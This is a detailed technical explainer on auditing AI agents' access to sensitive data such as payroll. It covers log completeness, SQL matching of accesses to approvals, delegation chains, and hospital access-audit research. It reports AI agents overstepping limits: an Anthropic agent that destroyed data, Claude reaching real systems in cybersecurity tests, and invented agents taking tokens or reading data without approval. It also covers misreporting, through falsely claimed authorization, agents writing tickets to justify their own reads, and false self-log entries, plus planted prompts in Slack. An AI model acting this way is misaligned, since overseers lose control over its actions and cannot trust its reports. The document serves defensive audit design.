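thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, treats the episode as an undignified mistake of a kind that is bound to happen somewhere. For sensitive data the more worrying point is that this agent destroyed something. Had it only read files, the same gap in logging could have gone unnoticed indefinitely, and any count of unapproved accesses would have been too low. By the end of August, Anthropic had extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents, and it was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker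 safeguards.

A search can miss records that exist. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude had reached real systems, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search, which relied on an AI agent, overlooked a set of transcripts. Staff found that set in August while gathering material for an outside reviewer, and it contained a fourth case. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious. An auditor should therefore get a list of every place that holds logs before searching any of them.

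### Testing whether the logs are complete

A company can find many of these gaps by making test accesses and checking that the logs record them. A test agent reads a decoy payroll record once an hour by each route an agent could use, such as the database tool, a shell command and an API token. Another program checks that each read reaches the central log within a few minutes, with every field filled in. It has to check the fields because a simple count would not catch events that lack the actor's name, like those OpenAI rebuilt.

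Covering every route matters more than making many test reads. If 300 test reads all appear in the logs, random losses are probably below 1%, but OpenAI's losses weren't random. One service lost its events while others kept publishing theirs, so 300 tests of the others would have missed the fault. One test read an hour on the affected service could have exposed it the same day.

The company should also compare counts between systems. Suppose that on one day the access check allowed 412 payroll reads, the database recorded 430, and the central log received 418. Twelve records were lost between the database and the central log. Matching operation identifiers shows that 409 reads appear at both the access check and the database. The check allowed three reads that the database never recorded, perhaps because the connection failed. The database recorded 21 reads that never went through the check,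 and these need attention first because someone or something has another way to reach the data. The totals at the check and the database differ by only 18, and they would have been equal if the database had missed 21 allowed reads instead of three.

The counts should be split by service and type of event. In a company that logs 50,000 events a day, of which 60 are payroll reads, losing all 60 changes the total by only 0.12%. That is easy to miss, but a fall from 60 to zero is obvious when payroll reads are counted separately. OpenAI now monitors for unexpected drops in each type of event. Low activity on a weekend can look the same as a broken log, which is another reason to keep running the hourly test reads.

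Numbering the reads helps reveal smaller gaps in the log. If the database numbers each read before sending its record to the central log, and the log holds 5,017 and 5,019 but not 5,018, then the record of read 5,018 is missing. Numbering can't reveal a read that never got a number.

The database should refuse any read of a sensitive resource that it can't record. A logging fault could then stop payroll, so the database needs room to store several hours of records locally until the central log recovers. Agents should have no permission to change or delete the local records or the central log, and the central log should have a different administrator from the database. Otherwise, an agent asked to tidy up could delete the records of its own actions.

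### What the law requires

In the United States, HIPAA's Security Rule requires hospitals, health insurers and their contractors to record and examine activity in systems that contain electronic health information, and to review those records regularly. The rule doesn't list the fields to record, so each organisation must decide which ones it needs to identify an agent and the person it acted for.

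A major HIPAA rule published in November 2026 does not change this duty because it amends the separate Privacy Rule, according to National Law Review's *United States Department of Health and Human Services Finalizes Major HIPAA Privacy* (2026). A revision of the Security Rule has been pending since January 2025. The government now projects final action in July 2027, according to Mondaq's *Final Action On HIPAA Security Rule Modifications Now Projected For July 2027*, and the revision would be the first change to that rule since 2013. The proposal would require organisations to keep an inventory of their technology and audit their compliance at least once a year.

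Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Other articles require the companies that supply and use these systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. These duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as National Law Review reports. For AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026).

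An agent that recommends individual pay rises could count as high-risk, while one that only compares average pay between offices probably would not. Article 12 also concerns events in the AI system, and is meant to help people spot risks and monitor the system. A company could comply by keeping a detailed log of what its agent did and still be unable to find out who approved a particular read.

### The privacy cost

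A detailed log can become a second copy of the data it protects. If the access record for Monday's reads included the results, the log would contain 2,100 salaries, possibly for years, where security staff could read them. ISO's draft assumes that an audit log contains identifiers and links to the health record but no other health information. Payroll can similarly record which employees' rows the database returned, but not what those employees earn.

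Identifiers in the logs can also reveal sensitive information. A list of the people whose files an investigator opened may be more sensitive than anything in the files. Replacing employee numbers with ordinary hashes gives little protection, because anyone who knows the format can hash all 4,200 numbers and compare the results. A hash that depends on a secret key prevents this as long as the people reading the log don't have the key. An auditor who needs a name can ask whoever holds the key.

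The logs also show how employees spend their time. RUN-318 shows what the analyst was looking into on Monday morning, and a year of runs would show working hours, mistakes and abandoned ideas. The company should tell staff what it records and decide in advance whether managers may use the logs to judge performance. It can also delete the agents' full transcripts sooner than the four records, because the transcripts contain much more about the employee.

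Full transcripts are also a security risk. When Anthropic's staff shared a malicious test prompt on their internal Slack, someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack and might pick it up. An agent that searches logs for unapproved accesses could likewise encounter hostile instructions in a transcript, so it should only be allowed to read the logs and report what it finds.

The payroll log therefore belongs in the inventory of sensitive resources, with its own owner and approval path. ISO's draft requires a policy on who may read an audit trail, but logging those reads is outside its scope, so the company has to add that logging itself.

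## Matching each access to an approval

Google Cloud's *Understanding and using Access Transparency logs* describes a commercial log that already links accesses to their approvals. When Google's staff or AI support agents access a customer's content, the log entry can list the approval requests that allowed it. That field is empty if the customer hasn't turned on approvals for the resource, so an empty field doesn't prove that a required approval was missing.

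The auditor has to compare every access with the permit's terms, because the pay agent could give permit number PM-3307 while reading bank details, which that permit doesn't cover. Where the log gives no permit number, the auditor has to look for a permit whose terms fit the access.

### The procedure

1. Take every access to a sensitive resource from the logs of the services that hold the data.
2. Translate each logged resource name into its canonical name.
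3. Find permits for the same agent, resource and operation that lead back to a recorded approval.
4. Keep only permits that were in force at the moment of access.
5. Test the access against the permit's scope, including the number of uses.
6. Set aside every access with no permit left, and check that the records are complete enough to judge it.
7. Look for a near miss in the same task run. A permit with the wrong times means the approval was late or expired, and one with the wrong terms means the access was out of scope.
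8. Look up the rest in the path table as it stood on that date. If it shows a route for asking, the agent skipped it. If not, the path was missing.

This query does most of steps 1 to 6:

```sql
SELECT a.*
FROM accesses a
LEFT JOIN names n ON n.logged_name = a.resource
WHERE (n.sensitive OR n.logged_name IS NULL)
  AND NOT EXISTS (
    SELECT 1
    FROM permits p
    JOIN decisions d ON d.id = p.decision_id
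    WHERE (p.agent = a.agent
           OR (p.agent = a.parent_agent AND p.allows_sub_agents))
      AND p.resource  = n.canonical_name
      AND p.operation = a.operation
      AND d.answer    = 'approved'
      AND d.recorded_at <= a.time
      AND a.time >= p.issued_at
      AND a.time <  p.ends_at
      AND in_scope(a, p)
  );
```

Here `ends_at` is when the permit expires or is withdrawn, whichever comes first. The company has to write its own `in_scope` to compare the person represented, the columns, the records and the recipient.

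The `LEFT JOIN` keeps accesses whose resource name isn't listed. An ordinary join would silently drop them, even though an unlisted name may belong to a copy of payroll. `NOT EXISTS` similarly keeps accesses with no agent name. The query tests one access at a time, so it can't detect a second use of a single-use permit. To find repeat uses, the auditor numbers the accesses under each permit chronologically and sets aside any beyond the limit. Retries with the same operation identifier count as one access.

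Step 7 checks only for approvals within the same run. Otherwise, if the pay agent had an approval in March, every unapproved read since then would count as "expired", even if the agent had stopped asking for approval altogether.

The path table in step 8 needs to keep a history of its changes. MariaDB's *Temporal Data Tables* describes tables that store every change, so that an auditor can query them as of any past moment. But the table can list a route while the request form is broken, so the company should also record when each route was working, and the lookup should use those dates.

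### Twelve accesses, line by line

This invented log covers Monday 30 November, the day of the pay study.

| Line | Time | Agent | Access | Nearest permit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 01:05 | Nightly report agent | Salaries, North and South | PM-3290: all salaries, 01:00 to 02:00 | Covered |
| 2 | 02:06 | Nightly report agent | Salaries, East and West | PM-3290 | Expired |
| 3 | 08:35 | Pay agent | Average pay by region | PM-3301: regional averages, all day | Covered |
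| 4 | 10:15 | Pay agent | Salaries, North | PM-3307: salary and region, one read each for North and South, until 17:00 | Covered |
| 5 | 10:20 | Pay agent | Bank details, North | PM-3307 | Outside scope |
| 6 | 10:40 | Query sub-agent | Salaries, South | PM-3307 | Covered |
| 7 | 11:05 | Pay agent | Salaries, North, again | PM-3307 | Outside scope |
| 8 | 11:30 | Coding agent | GitLab token | PM-3312: GitLab token, through the vault | Covered |
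| 9 | 11:32 | Coding agent | HR system token | None | Skipped path |
| 10 | 14:10 | Not recorded | Salaries, East | None | Cannot be determined |
| 11 | 15:20 | Pay agent | Exit interviews | None | Missing path |
| 12 | 16:40 | Pay agent | "Payroll summary" | PM-3301 | Covered |

The query returns lines 2, 5, 9, 10 and 11, and a count of uses adds line 7. Lines 1, 3, 4 and 8 match directly. Line 6 matches because the head of payroll's approval included sub-agents. Line 12 matches once the auditor recognizes "Payroll summary" as the reporting tool's name for average pay by region.

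On line 2, the nightly job overran and kept reading through a connection it had opened before 02:00. On line 5, the agent, table, operation and time match PM-3307, but the columns don't.

The head of payroll approved a single read, and line 7 repeats it. Line 7 belongs under "outside the approved scope", because the permit was still in force and the number of reads was one of its terms. The label "expired" would suggest giving the agent more time, when the fault is that the access check didn't count reads, though one could argue that the first read used up the permit. Before choosing a label, the auditor should rule out a retry after a lost reply. Here the database returned 1,080 rows at 10:15 and the agent received them, so the second read was a new one.

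For line 9, the path table lists the HR systems manager as the coding agent's contact for the HR token. The agent sent no request, and the vault released the token anyway. If the agent had asked, been refused and then taken the token, "skipped path" would still be the closest outcome, but the auditor should flag such a case separately because the owner had already said no.

The result for line 11 depends on which date's path table the auditor uses. The HR director listed exit interviews as sensitive on 23 November, but agents had no way to request access to them until 2 December. An auditor who used the December table would blame the pay agent for skipping a route that didn't exist on the day of the access.

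The database recorded only the analyst's account for line 10. Suppose payroll's rules let the analyst look up salaries in person but require agents to ask. The read was then allowed if the analyst ran it, but skipped a required request if an agent did. The auditor should name the record that would settle which it was, such as the identity of the program that connected. The auditor can still put a limit on the possible harm. Tallam argues that partial evidence should give an outer bound on what happened, and here the database shows that the query returned only East's 980 salaries.

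The five accesses without a valid approval can be counted as clear cases only if the permit log is complete. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes an invented firm that says a person approves every external e-mail its agent sends. One e-mail has no surviving approval, but the firm has lost the approval server's log for that hour. Zhao classes the e-mail as undecidable, because the approval may have been given and its record lost, and reports the lost log as a separate finding.

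A short gap in the permit records can affect much of a day. If payroll lost its records from 09:00 to 10:00, and permits last up to eight hours, a lost permit could have been valid as late as 18:00. Lines 5, 7 and 9 would then become undetermined. Line 11 wouldn't change, because there was no way to approve it.

Zhao also proves that it takes less evidence to disprove a claim that every access was approved than to support one. One access with no approval in a complete log is enough to disprove it. Supporting it requires independent records that would reveal any access the agent's team had left out. Without them, the same evidence would fit both a history in which every access had an approval and one in which an unrecorded access didn't.

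### Approvals that match too much

If the head of payroll had adopted a rule that agents may use payroll data "for business purposes", lines 2, 5 and 7 would all match it. The day's results would look much better, even though the agents had done the same things.

To find rules that may be too broad, the auditor can count how many accesses each permit or rule covers and rerun the match without the broadest ones. If removing one rule leaves 9,000 of 10,000 accesses unmatched, the owner should say whether they meant to approve all 9,000.

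An approval can cover many accesses and still have clear limits. Zhou and Zhang favour reusing an approval while its conditions hold, so that people aren't asked repeatedly. Zhao's example policy similarly lets a person approve a batch of documents for one recipient. A program can check whether a document was in that batch, but it can't check whether an access falls within an approval for "business purposes".

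The join can also match requests that nobody granted. Google Cloud's *Anatomy of an Access Approval request* explains that the history of past requests includes approved, auto-approved, dismissed and expired ones. A dismissed request can name the same resource and reason as an approved one, so a query that ignores the status will count the dismissed request as permission. The same query won't show which requests were auto-approved, a status that emergency accesses can carry.

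### Copies and cached results

An agent may read payroll through a view, which is a stored query that looks like a table. According to Snowflake's *ACCESS_HISTORY view*, the data warehouse's access log lists both the object named in a query and the base tables underneath it. Matching accesses to approvals by base table therefore finds payroll reads made through a new view. But if one company shares a view with another, the second company's log shows only the view.

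A copy is harder to trace, because the log lists later reads under the copy's name. Snowflake's log records the source table when someone clones a table or creates one from a query, so the auditor can start from payroll, add every table copied from it to the list of names, and then look for copies of those. The same log doesn't record data movement from replication, so the auditor has to find replicas in the inventory.

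Matching can miss reads that are answered from a cache. According to Google Cloud's *JOBS view*, the job history for its BigQuery data warehouse lists the tables a query referenced only if the result didn't come from a cache. Suppose the pay agent repeats its North query at 17:30 and BigQuery answers from the cache. The agent gets the salaries after its permit has expired, but a search of the job history for the payroll table misses the query. The auditor should select cached queries separately and look for the table name in the query text. Snowflake's access history omits calls to the function that retrieves an earlier result, so the auditor needs another record of those reads.

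### Clocks and bulk queries

In Zhao's case, the server logs an approval at 10:02:11 and the agent sends the e-mail at 10:02:14. If the agent's clock ran five seconds slow, the e-mail would seem to have gone out two seconds before the approval. When each of two clocks may be wrong by up to two seconds, no one can tell from the timestamps alone whether a permit covered an access made within four seconds of the permit's start or expiry. A permit number can resolve the doubt at the start, because an access can't carry the number of a permit that doesn't exist yet, but it doesn't help at expiry.

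The auditor also has to know what each timestamp means. Google Cloud's access log records both when the system wrote the entry and when the logging pipeline received it, and in the sample entry these times are about 13 seconds apart. Snowflake records when a query started. A query that runs from 16:59 to 17:20 would therefore be treated as meeting a 17:00 limit, so payroll should decide in advance whether the limit applies to the start or the end of a query.

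Bulk queries make scope harder to test. If one query returns 2,100 salaries and the permit covers only 2,050 of them, the auditor should report one access outside scope and 50 people affected. BigQuery creates a parent record for a script and a child record for each statement in it, so counting both would make one read look like two, and perhaps like a repeat use.

Logs can also overstate what an agent read. Google Cloud's access log records the most powerful permission type present, even if the access needed less. When a Snowflake query writes data and uses a condition to choose between columns, the log lists the columns from every branch. An auditor could raise a false alarm over bank details that appeared in the query but were never returned.

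### Agents that act for other agents

The query above lets a permit for the pay agent cover its sub-agents, which can be too permissive. Suppose the pay agent had given the query sub-agent access only to South's salaries, and only until 11:00. A read of North's salaries at 10:50 or South's at 11:10 would match PM-3307 but exceed the access the sub-agent received.

Tallam's method checks the whole chain. Let *K*₀ be what the first party in the chain could do, *K*₁ what the next one received, and so on down to *K*ₙ for the agent that made the access. After removing everything that had expired by then, the authority left is

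*K*\* = *K*₀ ∩ *K*₁ ∩ … ∩ *K*ₙ

An access passes only if it lies within *K*\*, which rules out both of those reads. The sets should show the permissions each party held when it delegated, since those may have changed later. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* similarly recommends logging the delegation chain as it stood at the call, along with the final token. With only the final token, an auditor can't check the links above it. The query looks up one parent, so longer chains need a lookup for each level.

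### Approvals written afterwards

Suppose the pay agent reads North's salaries at 08:50 through an old account, and the head of payroll approves the request at 09:00. If the query compares only dates, the read matches the approval, even though it came first. The read also matches if the approval form has an "effective from" field and someone enters 08:30.

The agent may then report that it had permission. *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) labels a report that an action was "performed with authorization" as false if the approval came after the action. An audit needs the same rule, because at 08:50 nobody had yet approved the read.

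The query therefore uses the time the system recorded the decision and ignores the effective date. People shouldn't be able to edit the recorded time. Teradata's *System Time* describes database tables that set it automatically and don't let users change it. If a rule starts next Monday, the permit's start time keeps the permit from covering earlier accesses.

The head of payroll may still have good reason to accept Monday's read on Tuesday. The log should record this as a dated review of the access and leave the outcome as "approved too late". If an owner keeps accepting the same kind of read after the fact, they should probably adopt a rule for it. Changing the old outcomes to "covered" would hide the evidence for that rule.

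### When to run the check

The access check should run the match before each operation, because that is the only time it can prevent a read. But it can't test accesses that bypass it, such as line 10 if the agent used the analyst's old account, and some conditions can't be settled before the operation runs. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) presents an algorithm for checking privacy rules afterwards. It shows that the algorithm can also run at each event if the rule needs no human judgement and sets no future duties, and all relevant past logs are available.

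A daily check can cover the logs of every service, but it has to run late enough for them to arrive. Snowflake's access history can be up to three hours late, and Snowflake says its log of access requests, which covers only listings in its data exchange, can be up to five hours late. If payroll's records had the same delays, an approval at 23:20 might not appear until 04:20, while the read it allowed at 23:30 could appear by 02:30. A check at 03:00 would then raise a false alarm. Running it at 06:00 would avoid this.

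Some records will arrive even later. Garg and colleagues treat each condition as true, false or unknown. Their algorithm evaluates the conditions it can, then produces a shorter rule containing only the unknown ones, which it checks again when more of the log arrives. Payroll can do the same with its undetermined accesses instead of rechecking every access.

Auditors should check once or twice a year for overly broad rules, missing logs and errors in the path table. These audits can't replace the daily run, partly because older logs may no longer exist. Snowflake's access history goes back 365 days, but BigQuery's job history covers only 180, so an auditor who starts on 31 December can't query BigQuery jobs from before 4 July. The company should save each day's results with the records used to produce them.

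### What a model can add

A model that reads the agents' transcripts can help with accesses the join doesn't resolve. For line 10, it might find the same query in the pay agent's transcript at 14:10, which would suggest a skipped path. Finding nothing wouldn't show that the analyst ran the query, since the transcript could be incomplete. A model can also suggest which table an unfamiliar name refers to, or find the tables in a cached query.

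Garg and colleagues applied their method to the 84 clauses on sending health information in HIPAA's Privacy Rule. They estimated that a program could check every condition in 17 of them and at least 80% of the conditions in another 24. In one of their examples, a program can check that the recipient is the patient's doctor, but a person has to judge whether the stated purpose counts as treatment. A model can also help with questions of purpose. For payroll, it could flag that exit interviews seem unrelated to a study of pay gaps, and the head of payroll could then decide whether the approval covered reading them.

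Neither a transcript nor an agent's notes can replace the decision record, however well a model reads them. In Zhao's case, one of the e-mails is confirmed from a user's account in the agent's chat window, but the approval server's complete log contains no approval for it. The e-mail breaks the firm's policy, although a model reading the chat could easily report that a person had approved it. No record can show what the person who clicked understood.

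Careful reading also can't make up for entries that the agent's software omitted or got wrong. Zhao cites an experiment that introduced 28 omissions and false entries into a log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain, which links each entry to the one before it so that later edits show, detected none of them, but a log kept outside that software revealed all 28.

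## Explaining the accesses that match no approval: evidence from hospital records

When no permit covers an access, other records may still show why it happened. Hospitals have the best-studied logs of such accesses, because many of them let staff open far more patient records than their work requires and look for misuse afterwards. They allow this because a refusal at the wrong moment can harm a patient, and nobody can list in advance every staff member who will need a record.

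### Exceptions that became routine

In Norwegian hospitals, a user's role normally determines which records they can open. For other records, many systems let staff grant themselves access by giving a reason, often from a list. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) analysed the logs of one such system. Staff granted themselves access too often and too widely for it to count as an exception. The logs were too large to audit for misuse, and many of the reasons in them were preset or uninformative.

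Two later works give figures for how common self-authorization was. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* (Yeng, Nweke and colleagues, 2021) reports that staff opened about half of 100,000 records this way, and that about 45% of 12,298 users did so. *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (Hystad, 2014), a Norwegian master's thesis, cites 54,096 uses in one month at eight hospitals and puts the share of records opened this way at 17%.

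The figures of half and 17% may differ because the first counts patients and the second counts each time a record was opened. If staff opened 100,000 patients' records about 318,000 times, 54,096 exceptions would be 17% of the openings and could have involved half of the patients. Both figures are second-hand, so they are best read as approximate.

Hystad also obtained first-hand data from a hospital trust in southern Norway. In August and September 2013, its staff used exceptions 33,577 times, and only 180 of these (about 0.5%) were for emergencies. Staff gave internal control or quality assurance as the reason 10,031 times. Another 6,733 uses were for enquiries from a clinician treating the patient, and 4,375 were for documents ordered by public bodies, lawyers or insurers. The trust's 588 secretaries averaged 19.9 uses each, compared with 7.6 for senior doctors, so secretaries accounted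 for about a third of the total.

These are ordinary office tasks that recur every week. When staff use an exception this often, the most likely cause is that the normal rules don't give them the access they need. Rostad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), concludes that access should follow the process of care. For example, a referral could itself give the specialist access to the patient's record.

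The reasons that staff enter are an unreliable explanation for any single access. Users told Hystad that people can pick the wrong reason, and an earlier project at an Oslo hospital found that a third of the heaviest users did not choose one consciously. The reasons are more useful in aggregate. Even if a fifth of the 4,375 document requests were mislabeled, the other 3,500 would be enough to justify designing a route for such requests.

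A fall in exceptions does not prove that a hospital has built the missing routes. The trust in Hystad's study gave some staff wider standing access than it had wanted, partly because those staff found the exceptions cumbersome. Wider access shortens the exception log, but staff may still be opening the same records with no better reason than before.

### An explanation as a path through the database

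Fabbri and LeFevre (2011), in *Explanation-Based Auditing*, tried to work out the reason for each access without asking the user. They observed that the hospital's database often already contains the reason. A log entry gives the time, the user, the patient and the action. If a patient, Alice, had an appointment with Dr Dave, the appointments table links her to him, which explains why he opened her record.

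An explanation, in their sense, is a path that starts from the patient in a log entry, passes through one or more other tables, and ends at the user in the same entry. An appointment between Alice and a different doctor does not alone explain Dr Dave's access, because the path does not reach him. If another table shows that the two doctors work in the same department, the path can continue to Dr Dave.

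An explanation template is a database query that finds every access with a particular kind of path. This one covers appointments:

```sql
SELECT l.entry_id, l.patient, l.staff_id, ap.day
FROM access_log l
JOIN appointments ap
  ON ap.patient = l.patient
 AND ap.doctor  = l.staff_id;
```

The first condition links the patient to an appointment, and the second links that appointment to the member of staff. Software can turn each result into a sentence for the patient, such as "Alice had an appointment with Dr Dave on 3 January."

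This query ignores time, so an appointment in March would explain an access in January. Fabbri and LeFevre's templates can include extra conditions, such as a date range. The range can't be too narrow, because hospital staff often record things late. In Healthcare IT News' *Cybersecurity 'context' matters when protecting patient data, expert says*, Fabbri, who by then also ran Maize Analytics, gave the example of a doctor who sees a patient but writes the note 24 hours later.

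### Finding the templates and the working groups

An administrator could write the templates by hand, but probably doesn't know every reason staff open a record. Fabbri and LeFevre therefore wrote software that searches for paths that explain many accesses and suggests those paths to the administrator.

Suppose the log has 10,000 entries and a template must explain at least 1% of them, or 100. The software first connects the patient to every table that mentions patients. If 6,000 entries concern patients with an appointment, it keeps that path. If only 60 concern patients with a special meal order, it drops that path and every longer path that begins with it, because further connections cannot increase the number of matching entries. It then extends the appointment path to the doctor. If the doctor is also the user in 1,300 entries, the path is complete and becomes a template. The search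 continues up to a set number of connections and tables.

With the same 1% threshold, the software found 277 templates in six days of real data, and 253 of them appeared in every period that Fabbri and LeFevre tried. An administrator could review that many. The review matters because the software selects templates that are common, and a common habit may still be improper. For example, if staff often looked up patients who shared their surname, and the search could compare surnames, the software might suggest a shared surname as an explanation for the access.

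Another difficulty is that the database recorded appointments with doctors but not which nurses worked with them. Fabbri and LeFevre inferred these working groups from the log, on the assumption that people who work together open the same records. For two users *u* and *v*, the strength of the link is

*W*(*u*, *v*) = Σ 1/*n*ₚ²

where the sum covers every patient *p* whose record both users opened, and *n*ₚ is the number of users who opened it. A record that only the two of them opened adds 1/4. One that 50 people opened adds 1/2,500, since it says little about who works with whom.

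A clustering algorithm then puts strongly linked users into the same group and divides each group into smaller ones. One group clearly matched the cancer centre. Another matched psychiatric care and included medical students who were on rotation there that week. These groups explained accesses better than the hospital's department codes, which separated doctors and nurses from the same ward.

The groups go out of date. In *Learning Relational Policies from Electronic Health Record Access Logs*, Malin, Nyemba and Paulett (2011) studied five months of logs from Vanderbilt University's medical centre. They found that links between individual users changed a great deal, while patterns between departments were more stable.

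### What the method explained

Fabbri and LeFevre tested the method on one week of records from the University of Michigan Health System. The log held about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 users to the records of 124,000 patients. Four handwritten templates explained 90% of the accesses. An access counted as explained if the patient had an appointment or a visit with the user, if the user had produced a document about the patient, or if the user had opened the same record before.

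Nearly all of that 90% came from the last template. The log contained only about 500,000 different pairs of user and patient, so at least 4 million of the accesses, or 89%, were repeats. The other three templates explained just 11% of first accesses, even though 75% of first accesses concerned a patient with a recorded event. In many cases, the record presumably named the doctor, but a nurse opened the file.

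Adding the working groups raised the share of all accesses explained to over 94%, measured on the seventh day with groups learned from the first six. If that rate held all week, up to 270,000 accesses would remain unexplained. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take up to 9,000 hours.

First accesses are the harder test. Fabbri and LeFevre took the templates that the software had found in the first six days and applied them to the first accesses on day seven:

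| Connections in the path | Typical explanation | First accesses explained |
|---|---|---|
| Two | The patient had an appointment with the user | 34% |
| Three | Two kinds of record, such as an appointment and a prescription, link the patient to the user | 51% |
| Four | The user belongs to the same working group as someone who had an appointment with the patient | 73% |

Adding more types of data explained more accesses, as did allowing longer paths. The shortest templates explained 13% of first accesses when they used only appointments, visits and documents, and 34% after the researchers added laboratory, medication and radiology records. The researchers had asked for those records because many of the unexplained accesses came from departments that serve the whole hospital, such as radiology and pharmacy.

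The departments with the most accesses still unexplained included those of nurses who insert intravenous lines, anaesthetists, and staff who manage health information. The nurses help patients on many wards, and the data did not include the reason each one had treated a patient. An unexplained access is therefore weak evidence of misuse, since there may have been a valid reason that nobody recorded. A later paper, *Explaining accesses to electronic medical records using diagnosis information* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2012), used patients' diagnoses to explain more accesses and leave fewer for people to review.

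### The curious colleague

A method that explains 94% of accesses is useful only if it leaves the improper ones unexplained. To check for false explanations, Fabbri and LeFevre made a fake log as large as the real one by pairing users and patients at random. They mixed the two logs and measured precision, the share of explained accesses that were real. With fairly broad groups, precision was about 93% on the first three tables. It fell to 66% after they added the laboratory, medication and radiology records, which means the templates explained about one fake access for every two real ones.

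Random pairs are also easy to reject. Only about 3 in 10,000 possible pairs of user and patient appeared in the real log, so a random pair will seldom share an appointment or a ward. Snoopers, however, choose someone they know or have heard about. The method is weakest when the snooper works in the part of the hospital where the patient is treated. If a nurse at the cancer centre opens the file of a neighbour being treated there, the group template explains the access, because the nurse works with the neighbour's doctor.

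Repeat accesses cause a different error. Suppose a clerk opens a neighbour's file for no good reason on Monday and on each of the next four days. Monday's access is unexplained, but the other four count as explained because the clerk had opened the file before. The report would show that the clerk had a reason for 80% of these accesses.

The remedy is to count a repeat access as explained only if the first access was. If records with an explained first access are reopened about as often as the rest, the overall share explained would be close to the share for first accesses, which was 73% at best. Staff probably return more often to the records of patients they treat, so the true share may be higher. But 73% is a fairer starting point than 94% for judging how much the other tables explain.

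Norwegian evidence suggests that improper access is common enough for these errors to matter. In one survey that Hystad cites, 17.6% of 395 doctors, secretaries and radiographers said they had read a patient's record without a professional reason. In another, at Oslo University Hospital, 13.6% of 264 staff (about 36 people) said the same. A pilot of pattern-recognition software at that hospital examined 7.3 million look-ups and flagged 29 as possible snooping. The hospital survey asked about any time in the past, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, the software flagged fewer look-ups than the number of staff who admitted to snooping, and Hystad rightly asks why it found so few.

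Later researchers have looked more directly at staff who open records out of curiosity. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Auditing Rules for Electronic Health Record Systems* (Hedda, Malin, Fabbri and colleagues, 2018) evaluated rules that flag staff who open the records of relatives or co-workers. Hospitals often used such rules, but few researchers had studied whether they worked. *Using statistical and machine learning to help institutions detect suspicious access* (Boxwala, Kim and colleagues, 2011) drew 26 features from two months of access logs and other hospital data to help identify suspicious accesses.

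A statistical score lets a reviewer see the most suspicious accesses first, which a yes-or-no template can't do. But a score is harder to contest, because a patient or an accused employee can't easily check a suspicion score of 0.83 the way they can check whether there was an appointment on 3 January.

A hospital could test its own templates on a more realistic fake log, one that pairs staff with patients who are on the same ward, live on the same street or share their surname, rather than with random patients. It would first remove any pairs with a known working reason. If the templates explained 150 of 200 such accesses, the hospital would miss three-quarters of that kind of snooping, even if the templates had explained very few of the random pairs.

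### A template for agents

A company can use the same method on the accesses that its matching query returns. The tickets its staff use to assign and track work can take the place of appointments. The path then runs from the table the agent read, to a ticket that lists the table, to the person assigned to the ticket, to the agent working for that person.

```sql
SELECT a.id, t.id AS ticket, t.assignee
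FROM unmatched a
JOIN ticket_tables tt ON tt.resource = a.resource
JOIN tickets t        ON t.id = tt.ticket_id
JOIN agent_runs r     ON r.person = t.assignee
                     AND r.id     = a.run_id
WHERE r.agent IN (a.agent, a.parent_agent)
  AND t.assigned_at <= a.time
  AND (t.closed_at IS NULL OR a.time < t.closed_at)
  AND tt.added_at   <= a.time
  AND tt.added_by_type = 'person';
```

Here `unmatched` holds the accesses without a valid approval, under their canonical resource names. The time conditions exclude tickets that somebody assigned, closed or edited at the wrong moment. The last condition requires that a person, not an agent, added the table to the ticket.

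In the invented log for 30 November, suppose a manager had given the analyst two tickets. The first asks for a pay study and lists the payroll table, and the second asks why people leave the company and lists the exit interviews. The template then produces these results for the accesses that lacked a valid approval:

| Access | Explanation found | Audit outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nightly report agent reads salaries after 02:00 | None; the job has no ticket | Expired |
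| Pay agent reads bank details | Pay study ticket | Outside scope |
| Pay agent reads North's salaries again | Pay study ticket | Outside scope |
| Coding agent takes the HR token | None; its ticket lists only the GitLab token | Skipped path |
| Unknown program reads East's salaries | None; the log gives no agent or run | Cannot be determined |
| Pay agent reads exit interviews | Leavers ticket | Missing path |

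The template explains three accesses but changes none of their audit outcomes. The manager who wrote the tickets could assign the analyst work but had no authority over payroll data or exit interviews. An explanation can also be misleading. The ticket lists the payroll table without specifying columns, so the template explains the read of the bank details even though the head of payroll's approval did not cover it.

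Hospitals face this problem less often, because a doctor's responsibility for a patient usually explains why the doctor opened the record and provides much of the authority to open it. In a company, the owner can learn from an explanation what the agent was working on, but still has to decide whether to allow the access.

Agents can also create the evidence that would explain their accesses. A hospital clerk's software usually can't give a patient an appointment, but many companies let agents open and edit tickets. An agent that has just read the exit interviews might write a ticket for the work and list the table on it. The query rejects that ticket, but it would accept one that a person had pasted in from the agent's draft. The ticket system should therefore keep every edit, with its time and author, and the auditor should ask the person who added the table why the task needed it.

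Two of the Michigan templates are risky when applied to agents. One explains repeat accesses, and because an agent can repeat a query thousands of times in an hour, a single improper read could be followed by thousands that count as explained. The other relies on groups inferred from the log. If six agents share an old account with broad permissions and all read payroll records they don't need, the clustering algorithm would treat them as a close working group, and that grouping would then explain the improper reads. A company should base its groups on assigned teams and projects instead.

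Explanations are most useful for deciding what to look at first. If 400 accesses in a month lack approval and tickets explain 320 of them, the auditor can investigate the other 80 straight away and send the 320 to the data owners, grouped by ticket. All 400 still count as unapproved. The auditor should also check a random sample of the explained accesses, since one made out of curiosity would be among them if the employee had a suitable ticket.

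### Preventing access or checking it afterwards

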